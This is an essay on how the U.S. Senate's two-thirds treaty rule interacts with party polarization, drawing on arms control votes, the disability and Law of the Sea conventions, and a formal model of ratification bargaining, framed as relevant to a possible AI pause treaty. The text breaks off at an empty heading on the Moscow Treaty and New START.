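# Party politics and the Senate's two-thirds vote: arms control and environmental treaties, and what they imply for an AI pause

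## How a treaty gets through the Senate

The president's diplomats negotiate a treaty and the president or an envoy signs it, but under the Constitution the president can bind the United States to it only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. Most votes in Congress need only a simple majority. Since one party almost never holds two-thirds of the Senate's seats, a treaty nearly always needs votes from both parties.

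How the two-thirds vote is affected when the parties move apart is disputed, and the record is mixed. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would outlaw all nuclear test explosions, with nearly all Republicans voting against it. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol, which set limits on greenhouse gas emissions, but no president sent it to the Senate. In 2010, however, thirteen Republicans joined the Democrats to approve New START, a treaty with Russia limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The two-thirds rule would also apply to an international agreement to halt or cap the development of the most advanced AI systems, if a president made it as a treaty.

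### From signature to ratification

The Senate gives its advice and consent to a treaty, but the president ratifies it, and may decide not to even after the Senate consents. Newspapers often get this wrong, and Rynearson makes it his first point in *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process*, an interview about his years drafting texts for senators.

In August 1789 George Washington went to the Senate in person to get its "advice" on a treaty before negotiating it. The senators sent the matter to a committee while he sat there in what one of them called "a violent fret", and he never went back. Law professor Michael Ramsey, who tells the story in the Heritage Foundation's *The Treaty Clause*, notes that presidents since then have negotiated first and asked for consent afterwards, though they often sound out senators along the way. Other governments know this and treat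 an American signature as a preliminary commitment.

After a treaty is signed, the president sends the text to the Senate, a step called transmittal. A president who expects to lose the vote, or who dislikes a treaty that a predecessor signed, can choose not to send it. The Senate has only informal ways to force the president to do so. Rynearson recalls a chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee who threatened to stall diplomatic appointments until the president submitted a particular agreement.

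A treaty that does arrive goes to that same committee, which can report it to the full Senate favorably, unfavorably or without a recommendation, or do nothing. Bills die at the end of each two-year Congress, but treaties carry over. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a treaty still in committee stays there when a new Congress begins. If the committee has reported a treaty but the full Senate has not finished with it, it goes back to the committee, which must report it again. A treaty remains available until the Senate disposes of it or agrees to return it to the president, which can take many years. *Treaties*, a chapter of Senate precedents from the Government Publishing Office, records returns in batches, in 1947 and 1952 among other years, and some of the treaties dated from as far back as 1910.

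The Senate rarely rejects a treaty outright. By 1999 it had approved 1,523 treaties and rejected 21, according to the National Archives' *Panama Canal Treaty*. These figures understate how hard it is to get a treaty approved, because they leave out treaties that sat in committee until interest faded and those that presidents held back from the Senate.

Once the committee has reported a treaty, the majority leader normally moves to bring it to the floor, which gives the leader a good deal of say over whether a vote ever happens. Senators may first amend the treaty's text, though they frequently agree to skip this stage. The text they finally vote on is the resolution of ratification, a short statement that the Senate advises and consents to ratification. Senators can attach conditions to it, and the labels matter a little:

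- A *reservation* changes what the United States owes under the treaty. In consenting to a treaty on incendiary weapons, the Senate reserved the right to use them where that would mean fewer civilian casualties.
- An *understanding* fixes how the United States reads a term, and a *declaration* sets out the Senate's opinion on some matter of policy.
- Other conditions mostly bind the president at home, for instance to certify something to the Senate or to report to its committees.

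The Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) traces the Senate's practice of attaching conditions to its consent to the Jay Treaty with Britain in 1795. The Senate consented on condition that part of an article on West Indian trade not take effect, and Britain accepted this. A president who dislikes the Senate's conditions cannot remove them and must either accept them or leave the treaty unratified. Changing the treaty's text is more drastic, because the president must then reopen negotiations with every other party.

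The Senate needs a two-thirds vote to approve a treaty but only a simple majority to add amendments or conditions. A bare majority can therefore add terms that drive away some of the treaty's supporters or that the other country will not accept.

Senate rules also let a treaty's opponents prolong debate to prevent a vote. The Senate can end debate with a cloture vote, which takes three-fifths of all senators in office, or 60 in a full Senate, and limits further debate to 30 hours. Cloture is usually easier to win than the treaty vote itself. With all 100 senators voting, it takes 41 to block cloture but only 34 to defeat the treaty, so opponents who are sure of 34 votes don't need to prolong debate. Cloture does use floor time, though, which is scarce at the end of a session. It also still takes 60 votes when senators are absent, whereas the treaty needs only two-thirds of those present,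 so if 88 or fewer vote, cloture becomes the harder test.

If the resolution passes, the Senate sends the papers back to the executive branch. If the president wants to proceed, the secretary of state prepares an instrument of ratification, which carries the Senate's conditions and the Great Seal. The two governments then exchange instruments or, if the treaty has many parties, each government deposits its own with a body such as the United Nations.

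The process described above applies to treaties in the American legal sense, meaning agreements that go through the Senate under the two-thirds rule. International lawyers use the word more broadly, for any binding agreement between states. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023) defines three alternatives to a Senate treaty. A congressional-executive agreement is authorized by both houses of Congress through ordinary legislation. A sole executive agreement is also binding, but the president makes it on the president's own constitutional authority. A political commitment is a promise between governments that has no legal force, though breaking it may still have consequences. Executive agreements of all kinds make up more than 90 percent of U.S. international agreements, according to estimates Mulligan cites, but whether they can replace a treaty on a matter like arms control is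 disputed.

### Why the framers chose two-thirds

The two-thirds requirement had a precedent. Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, a treaty needed the approval of nine of the thirteen states, and this rule became important in 1786. Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American boats in 1784. John Jay, the secretary for foreign affairs, was negotiating a trade treaty with the Spanish envoy, who would not give way on the river. On 3 August 1786, Jay asked Congress for permission to give up American use of it for twenty-five or thirty years. The northern states would have gained most from the trade and cared little about the river, but it mattered to southerners and western settlers more than almost anything else.

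*The United States, Spain, and the Navigation of the Mississippi River* (2024), from CSAC, a University of Wisconsin center that edits the documents of the founding, records the vote. On 29 August 1786, seven northern states voted to lift Jay's instructions to insist on the right to navigate the river. Five southern states voted against, and Delaware was absent. Seven states were enough to change an instruction but not to make a treaty. The dispute continued through the winter, with talk in the North of separate confederacies and threats in the West to raise troops. By April 1787, James Madison could note that the project was dead. The Constitutional Convention met the next month.

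Hugh Williamson, a North Carolina delegate to the Constitutional Convention, later said that the two-thirds vote went into the Constitution "for the express purpose" of stopping a majority from giving up the Mississippi. He owned a lot of western land, so he had a stake in that account. Ramsey is more cautious. He notes that the convention's records do not show how the supermajority first got into the draft, but thinks the likely sources were the Articles of Confederation's nine-state rule and the dispute over negotiating with Spain. James Wilson of Pennsylvania complained that the two-thirds rule would let a minority control the majority. A motion by Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts to require only a majority of the whole Senate lost by six states to five.

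Jay himself defended the clause in March 1788 in *The Federalist 64*, one of the essays urging New York to adopt the Constitution. He argued that a treaty is "only another name for a bargain". Congress can repeal a bad law, but one side cannot cancel a bargain at will, which is a reason for care at the start. To those who feared that two-thirds of the Senate would oppress the remaining third, he answered that every state had an equal vote there and that senators would be bound by whatever they approved. He also put great weight on the selection of senators by state legislatures, which he thought would keep out the "party zeal" that popular elections encouraged. That part of the argument stopped applying in 1913, when the Seventeenth Amendment gave the choice to voters.

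Some critics thought the two-thirds rule too weak and wanted two-thirds of all senators, or three-quarters of those present. Hamilton replied in *Federalist, no. 75* that any rule demanding more than a majority tends to hamper government and subject the majority to the minority, and that the convention had gone as far in that direction as it sensibly could. Counting only the senators present would also give a treaty's opponents a reason to show up. Hamilton called the treaty clause one of the best parts of the plan, but his defense of its supermajority was fairly grudging.

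The framers had a regional majority in mind. But the rule lets any bloc of just over a third veto a treaty, and party now often unites such blocs, as region did in 1786.

### Counting to 67

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, which is 67 if all 100 attend and fewer if some are absent.

| Senators voting | Yes votes needed | No votes that block |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 34 |
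| 99 | 66 | 34 |
| 98 | 66 | 33 |
| 97 | 65 | 33 |
| 90 | 60 | 31 |

A treaty passes when the yes votes are at least double the no votes, so each no cancels two yeses and absences can change the result. At 66 to 34 a treaty fails. If one opponent misses the vote, it passes 66 to 33, but if one supporter is also absent, it fails 65 to 33. A president short of votes can therefore benefit when an opponent who will not switch agrees to miss the vote. Two such absences help slightly more than one opponent switching to yes.

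A treaty usually needs votes from both parties, because one party rarely holds two-thirds of the Senate. According to the U.S. Senate's *Party Division*, a list of seats after each election, only the Democrats have done so since 1900, from 1935 to 1943 and from 1965 to 1967. Brookings' *Political Parties of Senators and Representatives, 34th* (2024) would add 1963 to 1965, because it counts 67 Democrats for those years where the Senate's list has 66. The last case is about sixty years old, and the Pew Research Center found that majorities have generally shrunk since then. If everyone votes and nobody defects, a president whose party holds 53 seats needs 14 votes from the other party. Even with 60 seats, a very good result by modern standards, the president needs 7.

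A party with two-thirds of the seats can approve a treaty alone if its members agree. The Jay Treaty passed by 20 votes to 10, exactly the two-thirds required, and the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center credits the Federalist majority with overcoming the minority's attempt to block it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the fight over that treaty helped create the first American parties. In January 1935, Democrats held 69 of the 96 seats, but the Senate still rejected membership of the World Court. The vote was 52 to 36, seven short of two-thirds, because Democrats were too divided to vote together.

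### Polarization and its measure

That sort of disagreement within a party has become much rarer. Polarization here means that the parties have moved apart, so members vote with their own party and against the other.

Political scientists usually measure party polarization with DW-NOMINATE, a scoring method that grew out of work by Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal in the 1980s. It uses every recorded vote in Congress to place members on a map, along with the yes and no outcomes of each vote. The method assumes that members tend to vote for whichever outcome is nearer to them, with some random error, and finds the positions that make the actual votes most probable. The map has two dimensions, but the first, which runs roughly from liberal at −1 to conservative at +1, explains most of the voting. Scores can be compared across Congresses because many members serve in several, and the method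 lets each member's position change only gradually. The standard measure of polarization is the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican. It has widened since the 1970s, when a fair number of Republican senators scored to the left of the most conservative Democrats. Since the mid-2000s, none has.

The scores are based only on votes, so they cannot distinguish a senator who objects to a policy from one who is just voting with the party. Nearly all of those votes are not on treaties, so a wide gap in the scores does not by itself show that a given arms control treaty will split the Senate the same way.

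Still, the scale helps illustrate the two-thirds rule. If all 100 senators are ranked from most liberal to most conservative, and support for a treaty starts at the liberal end, the treaty needs the 67th senator. In a Senate with 50 members from each party and no overlap between them, that is the 17th most liberal Republican. The 17th most liberal Republican was much closer to the Democrats in 1975 than now.

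## The view that party polarization has closed the treaty route

A president now needs votes from well inside the other party to reach 67, and might sensibly stop seeking them. Many scholars and former diplomats think presidents already have. Roll Call's *The Senate's treaty oversight has atrophied just as it's needed most* (2022) attributes the Senate's frequent failure to find two-thirds for a major treaty in large part to polarization, and says presidents have turned to agreements that don't need the vote. The Lugar Center, which the Republican senator Richard Lugar founded after leaving office, goes further in *Rebuilding Foreign Policy Consensus*, holding that treaties "have lost virtually all their usefulness" as a tool of foreign policy.

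On this view, as the parties move apart, the senator who holds the deciding vote on a treaty likes its terms less. That senator's party also gains if the president fails, whatever the terms are. A majority leader who expects a treaty to lose will use the floor time for something else, and a president who expects the same won't send it to the Senate. The president can still make a deal with other governments, but as an executive agreement or a political commitment, which a successor can usually drop more easily than a treaty.

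Senators may oppose a treaty because they dislike its terms or because they want the president to fail. Myrick (2026), in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, distinguishes the kinds of polarization behind these motives. Ideological polarization is the distance between the parties on policy, which DW-NOMINATE scores roughly measure. Affective polarization is dislike of the other party and its voters. Before the 2024 election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to judge a president's response to a fictional foreign crisis. Half read that the president was Kamala Harris and half that it was Donald Trump. People tended to approve of a response by their own party's president and disapprove of the same response by the other party's. A senator who answers to voters like these has little to gain from helping the other party's president, even on a good treaty.

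### What Peake and Schultz found

*Dysfunctional Diplomacy* (2023), by the political scientist Jeffrey Peake, covers the years 1949 to 2020 and concludes that polarization has made the treaty process unworkable. According to Clemson University, where Peake teaches, he and his students spent much of a decade coding about 1,000 treaties and more than 3,000 executive agreements, and they also counted the treaties that presidents signed but never submitted to the Senate.

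Peake judged the health of the treaty process by three outcomes, according to *Consequences of Party Polarisation in the US Congress on US Diplomacy*, Pop-Lazić's review of his book: how many treaties presidents sent to each Senate, the median time the Foreign Relations Committee took over a treaty, as estimated by a statistical model, and which treaties got stuck. Multilateral treaties fare worst, and Peake calls those the United States has left unratified, on matters such as human rights and the law of the sea, the "epitome of dysfunctional diplomacy". His data on executive agreements cover a shorter period, from George W. Bush's second term through Trump's first. Across these 3,045 agreements, he finds presidents relying more and more on their own authority.

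Peake also compares two similar treaties with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, the Moscow Treaty of 2002 and New START. The Moscow Treaty passed without a no vote and New START passed only narrowly, a difference he attributes mainly to the partisan setting. But by the New START vote in 2010, the parties were further apart and the president was a Democrat, so the comparison can't separate the effects of those two changes.

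Kenneth Schultz of Stanford University made a related argument in "The Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy" (2017). According to a summary by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, one of the four problems he describes is that risky undertakings, including treaties, become harder when they lack support from both parties. The retired diplomat William Burns drew on Schultz's study in The Atlantic's *Polarized Politics Has Infected American Diplomacy* (2020). In Burns's summary, Senate approval of treaties was once a regular event, became shakier over a few decades and was "nearly impossible" by the Obama years.

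"Nearly impossible" overstates how few treaties the Senate approves. Obama sent it 38 treaties in eight years, and it approved 15 of them before he left office and six more by the end of 2018, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. But approvals did fall steeply. George W. Bush sent well over 100 treaties, and the Senate approved most of them. From 1930 to 1999 it approved just over 15 a year on average, about as many as it approved during Obama's entire eight years.

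The timing doesn't fit the simplest version of the view well. The parties in the Senate had already separated by Bush's second term, yet the Senate approved his treaties at roughly the old rate. Presidents also began avoiding the Senate long before that. In the early 1970s members of Congress were already worried enough about executive agreements to pass a law requiring presidents to report them, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) recounts. If polarization reduced approvals, most of the drop came rather suddenly around 2009. That would make sense if distance between the parties mattered most when a Democratic president needed Republican votes.

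Just Security offers some explanations for the decline in treaties that are unrelated to party. The United States already has tax and extradition treaties with most of the countries it wants them with, and the end of the Cold War produced a burst of agreements in the 1990s that was bound to fade. These probably explain some of the decline, but they can't explain all of it, because a shortage of things to agree on should have reduced executive agreements too, and presidents kept making many of those.

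### Arms control votes since 1963

Arms control offers a long series of fairly similar votes. The table below starts from the list of major treaties in *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) but omits two entries. Both houses approved the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 by joint resolution, so the two-thirds rule did not apply, and SALT II never came to a vote. The percentages are shares of the senators in each party who voted.

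| Treaty | Signed | Senate vote | President's party at the vote | Result | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | 1963 | Democratic | 80–19 | 83% | 76% |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | 1967 | Democratic | 88–0 | 100% | 100% |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | 1969 | Republican | 83–15 | 88% | 80% |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | 1972 | Republican | 88–2 | 98% | 98% |
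| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 | 1990 | Republican | 98–0 | 100% | 100% |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | 1976 | 1990 | Republican | 98–0 | 100% | 100% |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1987 | 1988 | Republican | 93–5 | 98% | 91% |
| Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty | 1990 | 1991 | Republican | 90–4 | 100% | 90% |
| START I | 1991 | 1992 | Republican | 93–6 | 98% | 88% |
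| START II | 1993 | 1996 | Democratic | 87–4 | 100% | 91% |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1996 | 1999 | Democratic | 48–51 | 100% | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | 2003 | Republican | 95–0 | 100% | 100% |
| New START | 2010 | 2010 | Democratic | 71–26 | 100% | 33% |

Several entries differ from the published list, which has some errors. Kreps and her colleagues date the START I vote to 1994, when the treaty took effect, and so place it under a Democratic president. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* (1992) dates it to 1 October 1992, when George H. W. Bush was still in office. They make the same kind of dating error with the Non-Proliferation and Conventional Forces treaties. They record the Moscow Treaty vote as 94–0 in 2002, but the vote was in March 2003, and Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00043* records it as 95–0. They also date New START's signing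 to 2009 and put Democratic support at 90 percent. Obama signed it in April 2010, and ProPublica's *Senate Vote 298* shows no Democrat voting against it.

Democrats have supported these treaties almost unanimously since 1972, whoever was president. At least 88 percent of Republicans who voted supported each treaty from 1972 to 1996, including START II, which a Republican president signed and a Democratic president steered through the Senate. Republican support dropped starting in 1999, but only for treaties that Democratic presidents signed. In 2003, when the parties were already far apart, every Republican who voted supported George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty.

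This fits the view that party now decides such votes, but the evidence is thin, because only two arms treaties signed by a Democratic president have reached a vote since 1972. SALT II, which Jimmy Carter signed in 1979, would have been a third, but he gave up on it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Carter had a Democratic majority in a Senate where the parties still overlapped, yet he faced opposition from hawks in his own party as well as from Republicans. So a Democratic president could struggle to pass an arms treaty even before polarization had gone very far.

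The votes also can't show why a senator voted no. In Kreps and colleagues' formal model, a senator who is hawkish on defense behaves exactly like a less hawkish senator who wants to deny the president a win. They warn that the two are hard to tell apart in practice, but still conclude that polarization worsens the prospects for arms control, particularly under Democratic presidents, because it strengthens both motives. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019) partly dissents, arguing that opposition to New START was not unique and that ideology does not fully explain it.

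### The disability convention and the Law of the Sea

A treaty with no bearing on defense is a cleaner test of the polarization view, because hawkishness can't explain a vote against it. The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities commits governments to equal treatment for disabled people. It was modeled on American law, chiefly the Americans with Disabilities Act, which a Republican president had signed in 1990. It would have required little of the United States that Congress had not already required, and no industry stood to lose much.

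Obama signed the convention in 2009. On 4 December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for it, five votes short of two-thirds. Every Democrat voted yes, as did eight Republicans, three of whom, including Lugar, were about to leave the Senate. Bob Dole, a former Republican leader disabled by a war wound, came to the floor in a wheelchair to ask for votes. Burns, who was on the losing side as deputy secretary of state, says nearly all the Republicans walked past Dole to vote no, "bent on denying Barack Obama a victory of any kind".

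The opponents gave other reasons. Mike Lee of Utah argued that the convention threatened American sovereignty, and home-schooling groups feared that a United Nations committee would second-guess the parents of disabled children. Supporters answered that the committee could only make recommendations and that the convention would not change American law by itself.

Still, there is good evidence that the text was not the only reason for the no votes. Before the election, 36 Republican senators had signed a letter opposing a vote on any treaty in the short session that followed it, and 36 votes are enough to defeat a treaty whatever its text. Jerry Moran of Kansas, Dole's home state, announced his support in May but voted no in December. The party pressure need not have come from spite toward Obama. A Republican who privately saw no harm in the convention could still fear opposition from the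 home-schoolers in the next primary, and Lugar had lost his own primary that spring.

The same year, opponents stopped the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which sets rules for navigation, coastal waters and seabed mining. Bill Clinton had sent it to the Senate in 1994. George W. Bush also supported it, and the Foreign Relations Committee backed it by 17 to 4 in 2007, but it never reached the floor. In 2012 John Kerry, who chaired the committee, tried again with the support of the Navy and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. By the middle of July, 34 senators, all Republicans, had said they opposed it. That was enough to block it, and Kerry did not bring it to a vote.

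The senators objected to paying an international body a share of the revenue from some offshore drilling, and to international tribunals. Unlike the disability convention, this treaty did involve money and some loss of control. But its terms were the same in 2012 as in 2007, when several Republicans on the committee had voted for it. The president's party had changed, and so, to some degree, had the Republican senators.

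### What vote records miss

Senate leaders held back the Law of the Sea Convention, so the full Senate has never voted on it. Vote records leave out such treaties, and approval rates can rise when leaders keep treaties that would fail from reaching a vote.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of how open the treaty route is, because presidents can hold back treaties they expect to lose. In an invented example, a president signs 20 treaties. Ten are routine, each with a 95 percent chance of approval, and ten are contentious. In a friendly Senate the contentious ones each have a 70 percent chance, so the president sends all 20 and can expect 16 or 17 to pass, a rate of about 82 percent. If the chance for the contentious ones drops to 20 percent, the president may send only the routine ten and can expect nine or ten to pass. The expected approval rate rises to 95 percent, although the Senate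 has become much harder to win.

Roll calls can also overstate how contested treaties are. Most treaties in recent years have passed by unanimous consent, according to Just Security, so no senator objected and the Senate recorded no vote. Contested treaties therefore make up an unusually large share of those with roll calls.

Peake's counts of the treaties presidents sent to the Senate, and of those they signed but held back, avoid much of this. They still can't include a treaty that a president never negotiated because Senate approval looked hopeless. They also don't distinguish a president's expectations about the Senate from his own preferences. Trump sent only one treaty in his first two years, though his own party controlled the Senate. The most likely explanation specific to him, according to Just Security, is that his administration gave international agreements low priority. Bromund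 (2019), in *Treaties in the Age of Donald Trump*, defends that record by noting that the Senate approved six treaties in those years, only one fewer than in Obama's last two. But by Just Security's count, the Senate approved six of Obama's leftover treaties after he left office, so Bromund's six are probably mostly or entirely Obama's.

### Treaties that still pass

Peake's data stop in 2020, and the Senate has since approved several treaties by wide margins, so presidents do not rely entirely on agreements outside the treaty process. The United States signed the protocols admitting Finland and Sweden to NATO on 5 July 2022, and the Senate approved them on 3 August by 95 votes to 1. The next month it approved the Kigali Amendment, on refrigerant gases that warm the climate, with Republican votes. In June 2023 it approved a tax treaty with Chile by 95 to 2.

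The Chile treaty also shows how a treaty can get stuck when hardly anyone opposes it. The two governments signed it in February 2010, according to *The Senate Provides Its Advice and Consent to Ratification* (2023), but the Senate didn't vote on it for thirteen years. Only two senators, Rand Paul and Josh Hawley, voted against it. Paul, a Kentucky Republican, had for years kept a group of tax treaties from passing by unanimous consent because he thought their provisions on sharing information would weaken taxpayers' privacy, according to The Hill's *Senate ratifies long-stalled tax treaty*. The Senate took up several of them in 2019, when leaders gave them floor time.

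Paul's objections were those of one senator rather than a party, and they held up treaties under majority leaders of both parties. But polarization probably makes such objections more effective, because it uses up the floor time a leader would need to get around them. NOTUS's *Fewer Debates and Laws, More Nominees*, a review of hundreds of recent roll calls, found the Senate of 2025 and 2026 largely holding party-line votes on nominees. A tax treaty with 95 supporters has to compete with those votes for floor time.

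Foreign policy as a whole has not become as partisan as the disability convention. In the Niskanen Center's *Why foreign policy is still bipartisan*, political scientist Jordan Tama discusses his study of important votes in Congress from 1991 to 2020. He found that members of the two parties still voted together more often on foreign than on domestic matters, though less often over time. Myrick likewise finds American parties less divided over foreign policy than parties in countries such as South Korea or Israel. Both findings count against the idea that senators now reject whatever the other party's president brings them. They fit better with a narrower claim, that the route is blocked for treaties that activists in the opposing party have decided to fight.

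### Treaties in 2025 and 2026

Very few treaties have reached the Senate lately. In August 2026 the newest entry on the Foreign Relations Committee's list of treaties was one with the United Arab Emirates on legal assistance in criminal cases, dating from mid-January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office. The list omits some treaties, including the Finland and Sweden protocols, so Trump may have sent some in his second term, but any he sent have not been prominent.

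The United States makes many international agreements that are not treaties. The State Department reported 311 of them to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025, some legally binding and some not, according to *International Commitments* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit agency. In 2026 Trump announced a deal with Iran in a page-and-a-half memorandum, with no treaty vote. *The Iran Deal*, a commentary in Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, describes the Senate's check on international agreements as "practically eliminated".

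Tax treaties still go to the Senate for a two-thirds vote. In April 2026 the Treasury announced that the United States and Croatia had signed a protocol amending their 2022 tax treaty (EY, 2026). The Senate had not yet consented to the original treaty.

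## The view that the other party's votes can be won at a price

The Senate approved New START in December 2010, seven weeks after Republicans made large gains in a midterm election, which suggests that polarization had not simply made treaties impossible to ratify. Kreps and colleagues attribute the approval to a bargain. In their account, senators are warier of an arms treaty when it comes from a president they think soft on defense, but such a president can still get one approved by giving hawkish senators something they want, usually spending on weapons the treaty doesn't limit. They call this extra cost the ratification premium.

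According to an old saying, only a hawk like Richard Nixon could have opened relations with communist China, because nobody would suspect him of going easy on communists. Kreps and colleagues think that Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat Nixon beat in 1968, could have gone to China too, though "his ticket would have been more expensive". Schultz, one of the three, also wrote the list of polarization's dangers that Burns relied on, so their view is partly a refinement of the gloomier view.

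### A model of the vote

Their formal model has three main players. The president negotiates the treaty. The pivotal senator casts the vote that gives the treaty its two-thirds majority. The endorser is a senator seen as an expert, often from the Armed Services or Foreign Relations Committee, whose support signals to less informed colleagues that the treaty is safe.

All three care about the money left over for use at home and about their country's share of some international prize, such as influence over a region. That share depends on how much the country spends on its military compared with its rival. If the country spends a share m of its resources on its military and the rival spends f, each player's payoff is

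(1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

The first part is what remains for use at home. The fraction is the country's share of the prize, and g measures how much the player values it, so hawks have a high g and doves a low one. An endorser or pivotal senator from the other party may also gain an amount π, called partisan bias, if the president's treaty fails.

The president and the endorser know whether the rival will comply with the treaty or cheat, but the pivotal senator can only estimate the odds. The president decides whether to propose a treaty, the endorser decides whether to back it, and then the pivotal senator votes.

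As an invented example, suppose the United States spends 0.15 of its resources on its military and the rival spends 0.10, and the rival will sign a treaty only if both cut to 0.08. The table gives each player's gain or loss from the treaty, compared with having no treaty. If the rival cheats, it stays at 0.10 while the United States cuts.

| Player | g | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
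| Dovish president | 0.42 | +0.028 | +0.005 |
| Pivotal senator | 0.65 | +0.005 | −0.031 |
| Hawkish endorser | 0.85 | −0.015 | −0.062 |

### Why senators doubt a dove

The dovish president in the table benefits from the treaty even if the rival cheats, because this president wants to spend less on arms anyway. The president's signature therefore tells the pivotal senator nothing about whether the rival will comply, and the senator needs to be about 86 percent sure that it will before voting yes.

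A president with a g of 0.5 would gain 0.02 from the treaty if the rival complied and lose about 0.008 if it cheated. This president would sign only with a rival that was going to comply, so the signature is good evidence that the rival will comply, and the senator can vote yes without hearing from anyone else.

The pivotal senator can't simply trust the dove, because if the Senate always approved a dove's treaties, the dove would have reason to send it bad ones too. So without an endorsement, the senator has to reject some safe treaties. The dove's other choice, if the rival will agree to it, is a treaty with cuts small enough for the hawkish endorser to support unprompted.

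### Why a bought endorsement still counts

The endorser in the table dislikes the treaty even if the rival complies, but would back it in return for a side payment. A payment of 0.015 is enough if the rival will comply, but it takes 0.062 if the rival will cheat. The pivotal senator can see what the president paid, and can infer from a payment of 0.02 that the endorser knows the rival will comply. The endorsement is therefore informative even though everyone knows the president bought it. The president gains 0.028 from a sound treaty and can afford the 0.015. An unsound treaty brings the president only 0.005, far less than the endorsement would cost, and the high payment would reveal to the senator that the rival will cheat.

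Kreps and colleagues prove this result in a supplement to their article, assuming that the payment benefits the endorser and not the pivotal senator. If the pivotal senator also wants what the president is offering, the president could in principle use it to win that senator's vote for a bad treaty.

The concession is usually defense spending. A hawk who endorsed an arms treaty in exchange for a new highway would look corrupt, and colleagues would not trust the endorsement. Extra weapons that the treaty doesn't cover can be seen as part of the same security policy. The rival country has to tolerate them, and Kreps and colleagues note that Moscow does not seem to have objected to the increases that Carter and Obama offered.

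A dove might instead point to the Senate during the negotiations to get the rival to meet the hawks' demands. But the endorser can't credibly promise to ask for nothing more after the president signs, so a second round of bargaining at home is likely anyway. A president may also decide that the demands are too high and take a chance on the vote.

### What polarization does to the price

The same invented numbers show why hawkishness and partisan bias look alike in a roll call. One senator has a g of 0.65 and gains 0.01 from the president's defeat. Another has a g of 0.75 and no partisan motive. If the rival complies, the treaty leaves each senator 0.005 worse off, so both vote no. If either were the endorser, a payment of slightly more than 0.005 would change that senator's vote to yes.

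The two views differ on whether a concession can outweigh partisan bias. If it can, polarization means a president must concede more to get a treaty ratified, but ratification is still possible. If activists would punish a senator for any deal with the other party's president, even the largest concession the president could accept may not be enough. The disability convention looks more like the second case, and it is hard to think what Obama could have offered to win the votes for it.

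Polarization raises the pivotal senator's g as well as π, and Kreps and colleagues draw four predictions from this:

1. More presidents will have to settle for the deepest cuts the pivotal senator will accept, instead of the ones they would choose.
2. More presidents will look like doves whom senators won't believe without an endorser.
3. The smallest payment that wins the endorser will grow.
4. The cuts that a treaty can achieve will shrink.

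They test the model on two pairs of treaties, each pair with one Republican and one Democratic president.

### Nixon's bargain and Carter's

The SALT I agreements of 1972 were the first Soviet-American limits on long-range nuclear forces. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted each side to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, and the Interim Agreement limited new missile construction for five years. Critics disliked the Interim Agreement because it left the Soviet Union with more missiles than the United States.

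Nixon did make concessions. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, demanded new weapons at the last minute, the administration agreed to pay for the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. But Nixon had asked for extra Trident money before the agreements were finished, and his adviser Henry Kissinger later wrote that these were steps the administration was "determined to do anyway". Henry Jackson of Washington, a Democrat and the Senate's leading hawk, settled for an amendment calling for equal numbers in any later agreement, which Nixon was happy to support. Only two senators voted against the treaty.

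Carter signed SALT II in June 1979. He had already cancelled the B-1 bomber and spoken in his inaugural address of eliminating all nuclear weapons. Just after the 1978 midterms, Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for his National Security Council, counted 24 undecided senators and estimated that he needed to win 20 of them.

The Joint Chiefs came to support SALT II fairly easily, but Carter still lacked an endorser in the Senate. To please Jackson, the administration had put Jackson's protégé, General Edward Rowny, on the negotiating team. Rowny resigned on the eve of the signing, and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader, had helped Carter pass the Panama Canal treaties, but he was planning to run for president and publicly opposed SALT II within days.

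That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators trusted on military matters. Lawton Chiles of Florida told a reporter that arms control "hurts your head" and that most senators looked for someone they could rely on. In return for his support, Nunn wanted a bigger defense budget. He and two colleagues asked for real increases of at least 4 to 5 percent, while Carter had proposed 3. Carter resisted in July, partly conceded in October and announced an increase of about 4 percent on 12 December. Five days later Nunn and eighteen others wrote to him, still worried about American military strength relative to the Soviet Union. The invasion of Afghanistan later that month ended the treaty's chances.

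Kreps and colleagues think a dove had almost met the demands for ratification when events raised them out of reach. They cite Dan Caldwell, a historian of the debate, who thought the treaty would have passed in the second half of August. That claim is hard to test. Nunn never committed himself, and the Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by only 9 to 6 in November. Nunn also fits poorly as the model's hawkish endorser, because his DW-NOMINATE score puts him slightly to the left of the pivotal senator.

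The episode does show a risk that the model leaves out. In March 1979, three dovish senators wrote to Carter, urging him not to betray the spirit of the treaty by building up weapons it didn't cover. Building up weapons to win over hawks could therefore lose the votes of doves. Obama didn't have that problem in 2010, when every Democrat voted yes despite the spending. Polarization may have helped him by keeping Democrats together while he made concessions to Republicans.

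### The Moscow Treaty and New START

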